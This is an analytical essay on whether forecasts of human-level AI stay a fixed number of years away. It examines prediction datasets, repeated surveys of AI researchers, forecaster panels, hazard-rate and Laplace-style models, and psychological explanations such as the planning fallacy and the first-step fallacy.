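Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, which studies when human-level AI might arrive, had found the error while working on its own version of the collection. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results counted as single forecasts, and entries that were not really about general intelligence. If one person had made several forecasts within ten years, it kept only one. It also added some forecasts that the original search had missed, and ended up with 65.

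They also read the forecasts differently, recording the earliest year by which a person's statement implied that AI would probably exist, rather than a midpoint. "Within about 100 years" therefore counts as 100 years, whereas Armstrong's method might count it as 50. The median year was 2037, compared with 2030 by Armstrong's method, a smaller difference than one might expect. The median forecast put AI 30 years away, which is outside the 15-to-25-year band.

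AI Impacts calculated the correlation between the year of each forecast and how many years away it put AI. Correlations range from −1 to 1. This one would have been −1 if every forecast had named the same year for AI's arrival, and 1 if the number of years away had grown steadily. It was 0.13, so the date of a forecast accounts for less than 2% of the variation in that number.

That is some evidence for the constant-distance version of the joke, but very scattered data also tend to produce weak correlations. Suppose that the average predicted date never moved, that individual forecasts were scattered around it with a standard deviation of 50 years, and that the years they were made in had a standard deviation of 15. The distance would shrink by a year every year, but the correlation would be only about −0.29. With 65 forecasts, chance alone can easily shift a correlation by 0.2 in either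 direction. A result of 0.13 therefore counts against a fixed date, but it does not show whether the distance was constant, slowly growing or slowly shrinking.

AI Impacts also compared forecasts from before 2000 with later ones. The share of forecasters who expected AI within a given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two periods, which could well be chance. But most of the 65 people made their forecasts within twenty years of one another, so a change had little time to show up.

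The oldest forecasts don't fit the pattern. All six from before 1980 were shorter than the median of 30 years. AI Impacts put the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6%, the same as tossing six heads in a row. That calculation treats the six forecasts as independent, which is doubtful because the early researchers knew one another's opinions. Minsky wrote in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view. Still, the founders do seem to have put AI fewer years away than later forecasters did.

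Predicted dates slipped among AI researchers but not among futurists, a difference that the overall correlation doesn't show. The researchers' median predicted year went from 1988 for forecasts made before 2000 to 2051 for later ones, a slip of 63 years. Much of this is because the seven early forecasts came mostly from the very beginning of the field. The futurists' median went from 2031 to 2030. The numbers are tiny, with eight early futurists and six late ones, but the futurists look much more like people counting down to a fixed date than people who always say "twenty years".

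### Who is in the collection

Neither version of the collection is a fair sample of what people thought. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts estimate that by 2018 there were about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, including surveys, which varied in quality. Sixty-five forecasts are a small share of that total, and the people who made them had a lot in common.

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 by hand. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, and 18 came from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s around mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, where people discussed the Singularity and related subjects. Alexander Kruel, who belonged to a similar scene, collected another 23 in interviews in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for 46 of the 65, or about 70%. Muehlhauser's page gives 29 for the remaining "other" group, but this must be a slip, because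 only 19 are left.

Kruel's interviewees included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and the historian Richard Carrier. They all answered roughly the same questions at about the same time, so their 23 forecasts, over a third of the collection, are closer to a single survey than to a historical record. They can show how much people disagreed in 2011 and 2012, but not whether anyone had changed their estimate of how many years away AI was.

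The search method probably also affected which forecasts were collected. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders had been very active on Extropy Chat, so its contractors could most easily find forecasts by people in MIRI's own circles. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers who knew the machine-learning community better would have found a rather different set. He also found that secondary sources often misreport old forecasts, and much of the collection was compiled without seeing the originals.

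Optimists may also have had more reason than sceptics to publish forecasts, and not only in the field's early years. AI Impacts tested for this by comparing public statements with surveys that asked similar people for forecasts, whether or not they would have volunteered one.

The surveys gave dates very roughly a decade later than the public statements did. In three of seven comparisons the survey date was later, by 7, 11 and 23 years. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the public statements. The real gap may be larger, because the way AI Impacts records public forecasts makes some of them look later than they were. If an interviewer asks whether there will be AI by 2060 and the person says yes, AI Impacts records 2060, even if the person expects it in 2030.

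This kind of selection alone could keep AI about the same number of years away in published forecasts. If people mostly publish a date when they think AI is near enough to be exciting, published dates will look near in every decade, whatever everyone else thinks. The long gap in published forecasts after 1973 fits this. Surveys are a better guide to what a whole profession thinks, but regular ones began much later.

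### Do people put AI just before their own deaths?

Another folk theory, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. If so, the number of years they forecast would depend on their age. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the law in 2007 and named it after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

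If the law held, a 30-year-old would put AI about fifty years away and a 60-year-old about twenty. The number of years in published forecasts could then stay much the same for generations, as long as the typical age of forecasters did not change much. That would also discredit the forecasts, because their dates would have nothing to do with computers.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. The predicted year of AI was within five years of the forecaster's expected death in only 12 of them (22%). The law also implies that older people should give shorter forecasts, since they have less time left, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and forecast distance, which is practically zero.

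The two tests use versions of the same data, so they are not independent. They also don't rule out a little wishful thinking, since even people who ignored their own mortality would sometimes name a year close to their expected death. But the strong version of the law, in which lifespan largely determines the predicted date, is wrong for these forecasters.

### People who forecast more than once

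A collection of single forecasts, however well sampled, can't show whether individual forecasters keep postponing their dates. Suppose that in 1970 one person predicts AI by 1990 and never changes her mind, and in 1990 someone else predicts it by 2010. Both forecasts put AI twenty years away, but neither person has postponed anything. "AI is always twenty years away" sounds like a criticism of people who keep moving their dates, so checking it requires following the same person over time.

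The best early case is Good (1959), who guessed in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM's research centre, that AI was twenty years away, giving a central date of 1979. His estimate applied only if someone achieved AI within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. People tend to leave out this condition.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, introduced his next guess, 1978, with "For what it is worth" and added that he might be wrong. He said machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have to settle for machines that could translate languages and write uninspired music and poetry. He gave no margin of error for the date, although he gave one of a factor of ten in either direction for the cost.

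In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century. He could still have expected the machine in 1978, because this statement only set a deadline. By 1970, however, he had changed his mind. The abstract of his paper *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) says only "a few decades", but Muehlhauser found a more exact forecast in the text of about 1994, give or take ten years.

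Good's central dates were therefore 20, 16 and 24 years away, an average of 20. Between 1962 and 1970 he pushed the date back 16 years, though only eight had passed. His targets differed slightly, and an ultraintelligent machine is harder to build than a useful artificial brain. That may explain some of the delay, but probably not much, since the machines he imagined in 1962 were already supposed to outdo Newton. He is about as close as a real forecaster comes to always putting AI the same number of years away. To his credit, he revised his date eight years before the old one ran out.

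Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept to roughly the same date, so the number of years left in his forecast has fallen over time. He has described his forecast for 2029 as one of his "key (and consistent) predictions". Grace also noticed in the data that his date hardly changed from one occasion to another, whether or not he backed it up with trends in computer hardware. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and one of Kruel's interviewees, has also kept to roughly the same date, about 2028.

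A forecaster can keep the same date for years and still be wrong. They may keep it because events have gone as expected, or because nothing would change their mind, and the unchanged date doesn't show which. But a fixed date can be checked when it arrives. As of October 2026, Legg's date is about two years away, and Kurzweil's is a year after that.

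## Has the expected date moved further off when researchers are surveyed again?

Kurzweil and Legg are individuals who chose to publish their dates. Repeated surveys can show whether AI researchers as a group keep pushing back the date by which they expect human-level AI.

The oldest survey worth using dates from 1972, when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists when machines would match the intelligence of an adult human. Of the respondents, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50 (the total is 101% because of rounding). They answered near the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak years of AI hype, yet most gave answers well beyond ten years. The median answer was between 20 and 50 years, or between 1992 and 2022. Those who said 20 years or less were wrong, but the largest group, who said more than 50, could still be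 right.

Other researchers ran surveys in 2009, 2011 and 2012–13, but the longest-running series started only in 2016.

### Four surveys in eight years

AI Impacts has now run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, asking them about two targets. *High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents are asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human matters in itself, such as jury service.

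| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The dates in the first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the third survey. The dates for the fourth survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts did not publish that survey until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally gave the 2022 forecast as 37 years, or 2059. The preprint of the journal article (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) attributes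 the one-year difference from the table to small changes in code and data cleaning.

Each date is the year by which respondents, on average, gave the target a 50% chance. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. People usually call this the median forecast, although it is not quite the median researcher's answer.

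Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date barely moved, which fits the fixed-date pattern. Six years passed and the forecast distance shrank by seven. The date then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. None of the three patterns fits the whole period, in which the distance fell by 27 years in about eight.

The expected date for full automation changed differently at first. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, so anyone who checked in 2022 could reasonably have said that it was getting further away. By December 2024, the expected date was 66 years earlier than the 2022 estimate and 38 years earlier than the 2016 one.

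The longer comparison, with Michie's 1972 survey, supports the joke better. The middle answer then was 20 to 50 years, and in 2016 the forecast for HLMI was 45. The expected date had slipped by 39 to 69 years in 44 years, so human-level AI seemed about as far away as before, or further. The comparison is rough, because Michie had only 67 respondents and asked a different question, but it fits a constant or growing distance much better than a fixed date. The distance was never ten years, though, and researchers' forecasts for HLMI only reached the folk theorem's 15 to 25 years in 2023, after the expected date had started to get earlier.

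Why did it jump then? Grace and colleagues ran the 2022 survey in the summer, a few months before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and the next one in October 2023. A year of surprisingly fast progress would be a good reason to change an answer. But the same year also brought two widely publicised open letters about AI safety and a great deal of public attention, and the survey can't separate the effect of evidence from the effect of mood. It is also a little odd that the dates for 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average while the date for doing every task moved 13. (Respondents expected most of the individual tasks within about ten years, so those dates had less room to move.)

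### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In the 2016 survey, respondents put full automation 75 years after HLMI. The gap was 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. These gaps are surprising because the two targets sound nearly identical. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, as HLMI requires, they can do every task in every job. HLMI should therefore bring full automation, or something very close to it.

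The difference in answers can't come from asking different kinds of people, because the questions were assigned at random. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they mention several differences between the questions.

The survey told only the respondents who were asked about HLMI to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A respondent who expects a war or a collapse might therefore give a later date for full automation. This could explain part of the seventy-year gap, but respondents would have to expect a lot of disruption for it to explain all of it.

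The preceding questions were also different. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Such questions encourage people to think of obstacles, whereas it is easy to give a date for "every task" without picturing any particular task.

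In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated count somewhat against this, because the five most common categories did not include manual trades such as building or plumbing. AI researchers seem to think that jobs like their own will be among the hardest to automate, as the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. The rest of the top five were healthcare practitioners, managers, and people in arts, media and sport.

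Another suggestion is that some respondents ignored the instructions and estimated when the machines would be adopted. Employers could take decades to replace every worker with a machine that already exists, so this could add many years to the estimates. The full-automation date would then partly reflect expectations about economics and law, which would make it a poor test of whether AI itself is getting nearer.

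*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports the 69-year gap but describes HLMI as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The AI Impacts surveys set a much higher bar, which was doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave such different dates for two targets that both involved doing everything, which is puzzling. The review's definition makes the gap look almost sensible, since a machine that can do *most* jobs might well come long before one that can do all of them.

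Smaller changes of wording matter too. Half the respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half were given fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the chance of HLMI within each. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. There is no good way to tell which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

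They also made an indirect estimate by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and assuming that progress would continue at the same pace. The median projection reached human level in the respondent's own area in 19 years. The survey therefore produced estimates of 17, 19, 34 and 93 years for something like human-level AI, and the published 24 years for HLMI is a compromise between two of them.

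Analysts can change the headline date without running a new survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers about tasks with those about occupations, whereas earlier summaries had plotted only the answers about tasks. Pooling would have produced a date later than 2047 from the same answers. The report also recommends showing the range covered by the middle half of respondents, which is sensible because a single year hides how much researchers disagree.

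All this makes the level of any survey forecast hard to trust. The change from one AI Impacts survey to the next is more reliable, because the questions have stayed almost identical and both versions have been used each time. Even the half of the 2023 respondents with the longer forecast, 34 years, expected a shorter wait than the two halves combined had in 2022. When surveys ask different questions, a difference of ten or twenty years between their forecasts may not reflect any change in expectations about AI.

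### New people each time

The surveys, like the collections of published forecasts, are weaker evidence because they do not follow the same people over time. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so many respondents were probably not in the field in 2016. The average date could have moved from 2061 to 2042 without anyone changing their mind, if newcomers expected HLMI sooner than the people they joined or replaced.

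The pool of people invited has also changed. In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it widened the pool to six conferences and journals. The new groups gave answers similar to those from the original two, so the wider pool is not a serious problem for the comparison. The jump between 2022 and 2023 is also unlikely to be luck. Grace and colleagues tested it on the respondents who had chosen the years and got a p-value of 0.0001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in ten thousand tries.

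A low response rate is harder to deal with. Grace's *FAQ*, which defends the surveys' methods, puts it at 15% in 2023 and somewhat higher in 2016. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Surveys this large often have response rates no higher than this, and Grace cites a similar survey of AI researchers with a rate of 4%. Still, about nine out of ten people invited in 2024 did not answer, and their views could be different.

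Grace tried to limit selection bias by paying respondents, sending many reminders and describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. She also looked up the backgrounds of people who had not responded in 2023. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person, and they expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else. If they made up 40% of the people invited, they would make up about 34% of those who answered, which would move the overall date later by less than a year. That bias is too small to explain a 13-year jump, and it works in the wrong direction.

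Researchers' opinions about AI may bias the surveys more strongly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. People fascinated by smarter-than-human machines may be more willing than others to spend a quarter of an hour answering questions about them, and may also expect such machines sooner. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about how such machines would affect society, so this group is probably too small to determine the result. But researchers can be optimistic about AI without having thought much about its effects.

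The researchers missing from the sample may matter more. Frontier AI companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the people it surveys, so their staff are probably underrepresented. Portfolio also notes that the median expert in another panel expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. If those companies' researchers agree with their bosses, their absence makes the survey date too late. In that case, their growing absence would also have pushed the date later from one survey to the next, but it moved earlier.

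AI Impacts published the 2042 forecast 21 months after researchers answered the survey. In one recent year, the expected date had moved by 13 years, so it would be wrong to quote 2042 as what researchers expect in late 2026.

### A panel that follows the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by surveying the same panel repeatedly. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 panellists who estimated AI's impact on society by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in April or May 2026. They used a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the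 participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. So at least some of the movement in expert opinion comes from individuals changing their minds, though only slightly, and about AI's impact rather than dates.

The institute counts a commercially available system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year in which this would happen if it did. The median chance was 80% for both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

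The "if" makes 2050 sound earlier than it is. With an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and half of that chance falling by 2050, the plain chance of agreement by 2050 is only 40%. To get to 50%, one needs the year by which 62.5% of the conditional chance has accumulated, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The experts put half of it by 2050 and three-quarters by 2065, so the year is roughly 2057. (This treats the panel's medians as if one person held all of them, so it shouldn't be taken too exactly.)

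The date when panellists agree that a machine has met the definition may also differ from the date most people care about, which is when a machine actually meets it. Panellists might agree years late or too soon. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had trouble with this kind of question. *Introducing LEAP*, its report on an earlier round, presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress. After criticism, the institute reworded the result to say that the average expert thought 23% of panellists would consider rapid progress the best description of AI in 2030. An expert could expect that while being almost certain that those panellists would be wrong.

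The panel's AGI is in several ways an easier target than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and can cost more than a person, yet its date is later than the 2042 in the latest AI Impacts survey. The definition alone can't explain the later date, but the two groups also have different members and answered very different questions. A single round of dates can't match or contradict any of the three patterns, so the panel can't help test the joke until its members date AGI again.

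### The latest readings

Not every recent forecast has moved earlier. The median date for "weakly general AI", a less demanding target than AGI, moved later between August 2025 and July 2026 on Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit and revise forecasts. The expected wait would still have shortened if the date moved by less than the eleven months that passed. People also join and leave the site, so the median can change without anyone changing their mind.

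Small groups of forecasters also move their expected dates both later and earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to the update's title, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, will probably happen in 2027 "after all". The words "after all" suggest that the group had come to doubt this.

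Researchers in a newer poll gave far shorter forecasts than those in any of the AI Impacts surveys. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or about 2029 to 2031.

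This survey is too different from those in the table to show that the date has moved another decade closer. Its sample is tiny, and doing a wide range of intellectual work as well as a trained person is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said that it already existed or would within five years, so at least 19 people must have said both. Unless they think the breakthrough has already happened, they are predicting when someone will have a new idea, which is the kind of forecast that Armstrong and Sotala thought people were worst at making.

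## Why might a forecast stay the same distance away?

A forecaster who thinks AI is waiting on a new idea can have a good reason to give the same answer every year. Suppose that human-level AI needs one breakthrough, and that researchers are equally likely to make it in any year, however long they have already been trying. The chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet, is its *hazard rate*, and here the hazard rate is constant. As Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect*, the same is true of a radioactive atom, so its expected remaining lifetime is the same however long it has already lasted.

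### Ten years, every year

Call the hazard rate p. The chance of getting through one year without the breakthrough is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The median wait is the n that makes this chance one half:

median wait = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − p)

If AI has a constant 6.7% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is ten years whatever the date. A forecaster who believes in that rate should therefore say "ten years" in 1960, in 1990 and in 2020.

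The same belief also determines how surprising it is that AI has not arrived. The table gives the chance of no arrival for three forecasters who never change their answer. Seventy years is the time from the Dartmouth workshop to 2026.

| The forecaster always says | Yearly chance of arrival | Chance of no arrival in 50 years | Chance of no arrival in 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten years" | 6.7% | 3% | 0.8% |
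| "Twenty years" | 3.4% | 18% | 9% |
| "Thirty years" | 2.3% | 31% | 20% |

Someone who has sincerely said "ten years" since 1956 would have to believe that something with less than a one in a hundred chance had happened, and should have given up that forecast long ago. Someone who has always said "thirty years" has been only mildly unlucky.

### Learning from failure alone

Nobody knows the hazard rate, which is the chance that AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already, and every year without AI makes the high rates less believable. How much should that lengthen the forecast?

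A simple calculation starts by giving each possible yearly rate r a weight proportional to e^(−br), so that low rates are the most plausible. The number b sets how quickly the weight falls as r rises. At rate r, the chance of seeing no AI for t years is e^(−rt). Multiplying the weight by this chance gives e^(−(b + t)r), which is the starting formula with b + t in place of b. Averaged over all rates, the chance of a further s years without AI is (b + t) ÷ (b + t + s), which is one half when s equals b + t.

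The median wait therefore starts at b years and grows by one year every year. Someone who predicted a twenty-year wait in 1956 and has since learned only that AI has not arrived should have predicted forty years in 1976 and should predict ninety in 2026. The predicted date moves two years later for each year that passes.

This is the growing-distance pattern, so a forecaster who keeps the distance constant must be getting other evidence or making a mistake. The other evidence would be signs of progress, and in this simple model they have to bring the date forward by one year every year, which cancels half of the slippage. Keeping the *date* fixed requires twice that shift. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, gave 2027 as his median date in December 2022 and still gave it in January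 2025. His forecast distance fell from five years to two without AGI arriving, which makes sense only if he thought he was seeing very fast progress.

An attentive forecaster who sees moderate progress could thus keep giving the same distance. But it would be a strange coincidence for good news to cancel bad news almost exactly for decades. Forecasts from individual years can show whether someone is paying attention or answering from habit. An attentive forecaster's distance should grow after disappointments and shrink after successes, while a habitual answer stays the same.

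A forecast can also stay about the same distance away because the forecaster was too sure at the start. Dorsch, in *The Lindy Effect*, a blog post with the same title as Ord's paper, gives the algebra for a wider family of starting beliefs, some much firmer than others. Elapsed time lengthens the forecast in the same way, but by less when the belief is firmer. Someone might start at "twenty years" and be as sure of the hazard rate as if ten such breakthroughs had already happened at that pace. After seventy years of failure, they should forecast another 25 years, not 90.

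Ord's analysis implies another way a forecast can get stuck. The wait keeps growing only if the forecaster accepts that the hazard rate might be arbitrarily close to zero. Somebody who is certain that the yearly chance of AI is at least 3.4% can never give a median of more than twenty years. If they start with a shorter forecast, it will rise towards twenty years as time passes without AI, and then stay there.

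The hazard rate, or yearly chance of success, doesn't have to be constant either. It has presumably risen since 1956, because AI now has many more researchers and much faster computers. Ord shows that if the chance rises in proportion to the time elapsed, but nobody knows how steeply, the median wait still grows by about five months a year. If the chance rises exponentially, the effect disappears and the wait can shrink. Computing power has grown roughly exponentially, but much of the disagreement is about whether the chance of building human-level AI grows with it.

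### How much should seventy years count?

Tom Davidson, then at the Open Philanthropy Project, made the most thorough attempt to put numbers on this argument in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and afterwards learned only, once a year, how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. By AGI he means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

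Davidson begins with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that after n failures in a row, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). If each year from 1956 counts as one try, 64 failures give a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the same rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten, which is more optimistic than Simon ever was.

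Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a starting chance based on other cases, such as ambitious goals that whole scientific fields have pursued and inventions that changed the nature of work. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 a year, with 1/300 in the middle, and calls all his arguments for these numbers "fairly weak". In his preferred version, a starting chance of 1/N falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives the example of a 1/100 chance that falls to 1/200 after a hundred failures. Each year of failure again adds a year to the median wait.

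How much a long run of failures should lower a forecast depends heavily on where the forecast started. After 64 failures, a starting chance of 1/300 drops by less than a fifth, to 1/364, while a starting chance of 1/20 drops by three-quarters, to 1/84. The record since 1956 should therefore greatly lower the estimate of anyone who reasons as Simon did, but barely change that of someone who always expected AI to take centuries. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it won't come soon, and that a very low estimate has to rest on an initial belief that AGI would be extremely hard to build.

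He also counts effort instead of years. If each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers is one try, a decade contains many more tries when the field is expanding. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts researchers' work and 15% when he counts the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Combining these with a few other variations, he arrives at 8% and finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

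The 8% is easy to misuse because Davidson deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were and how quickly they were improving, which some people regard as the most important evidence. His number is a starting point for someone who hasn't yet looked at any AI system, and nobody in 2026 is in that position.

An even blunter version of the method uses only age. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed that, if there is nothing special about the moment of asking, a thing that has lasted t years has a 95% chance of lasting between t/39 and 39t more. For the seventy-year absence of human-level AI, that means another 1.8 to 2,730 years. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that such predictions succeed too easily. Gott gave the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, between 3.15 and 4,800 more years, and anyone could have given a range that wide without doing any analysis.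 The same objection applies to the range for AI. In 2026 Ord argued, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and a method that ignores most of that evidence certainly can't do so.

### Forecasters whom nobody checks

Most real forecasters relied on judgement rather than calculation, and psychologists have found that people misjudge how long things take in a fairly regular way. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, even when similar ones have overrun before. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. When asked how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible, they said 49 days on average.

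The planning fallacy is a good explanation for why forecast dates are too early, but a poor one for why they stay the same distance away. Suppose that AI is forty years away and that a forecaster always allows half the time needed. The first forecast is twenty years. Twenty years later the forecast is ten years, and ten years after that it is five. The forecast date moves back by half a year each year, but the distance still shrinks. The 2006 exchange about fusion showed the same pattern. For the distance to stay constant, researchers would have to discover new work as fast as they finished the old.

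Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between steady work and insight also affects how a forecast should change over time. If a forecast is based on steady work, the predicted date should get closer each year, as the dates that Moravec and Kurzweil derived from computer power mostly did. If it depends on an insight, the date should stay the same number of years away until somebody has the idea, and then jump, like the expected wait for a radioactive atom to decay. Armstrong and Sotala complain that many people who argue from faster computers to AI never show that no further insight is needed, so their predicted date may arrive without AI.

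Forecasters would presumably improve if they regularly found out how accurate they had been. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for forecasts of ten years or more that somebody had properly checked, and found very little he could learn from. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known studies had gone back to see whether the forecasts came true. Many were also too vague to check. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else, or one that was merely good at chess.

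He thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoids most of these problems, but in the results Tetlock published in 2005, "long-term" mostly meant three to five years. An AI researcher who predicts at 45 that AI is twenty years away will get one result, around retirement.

Armstrong and Sotala review the conditions under which experts usually judge well, such as repetitive tasks, quick feedback and problems that can be split into parts. They find that only one condition, that people expect some errors, clearly holds for AI timelines. They advise forecasters to break the problem up and name intermediate steps that can be checked sooner. Some forecasters do this, but Armstrong and Sotala think a surprising number simply report a feeling.

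A lack of feedback explains how a bad forecasting habit could last for sixty years, but not why forecasters would say "twenty years" rather than five or eighty. The incentives behind Bostrom's "sweet spot" would explain that choice, and they would keep the forecast the same distance away regardless of progress in research.

It is hard to prove that forecasters choose near dates to attract attention. Surveys, which bring respondents no attention, do give later dates than published forecasts, but the same gap would appear if everyone was sincere and only the optimists published. There is less support for the idea that forecasters pick a date safely after their own retirement. If they did, older researchers should give shorter forecasts, and AI Impacts found no such tendency. Comparing AI forecasts with old forecasts for other technologies, as Muehlhauser suggested, would be a better test.

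### Easy problems first

The most interesting explanation comes from *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, an attack on the field that Dreyfus (1965) wrote for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He repeatedly saw an early, dramatic success in AI followed by optimism, and then by unexpected difficulties that people were slow to report. This explanation does not require anyone to be lazy or self-interested.

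Dreyfus had plenty of examples. Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it. Their later, more general problem-solving program then ran into trouble, and in 1962 Newell admitted, with what Dreyfus called rare candour, that most of the problems of organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved. Their chess program lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice, around the time a philosopher told a symposium that machines already played a good game of chess.

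Dreyfus also found a short-term forecast that had already failed by the time he wrote. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved theorems in geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. An admirer had praised Gelernter's program for discovering a new proof that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed. Dreyfus found that the theorem was the elementary one about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, and that Pappus of Alexandria had published the proof in about 300 AD.

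Machine translation was the most expensive case. Programming a dictionary that replaced words one by one was easy, and five US government agencies spent about $16 million over the next ten years trying to get from there to good translations. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on the problem himself, explained why a working system had once seemed "just around the corner". Researchers had quickly solved many problems, but those were the simplest, and the few left were very hard. Bar-Hillel gave the name *first-step fallacy*, which Dreyfus later took up, to the mistake of treating a successful first step as evidence that the last one will succeed too.

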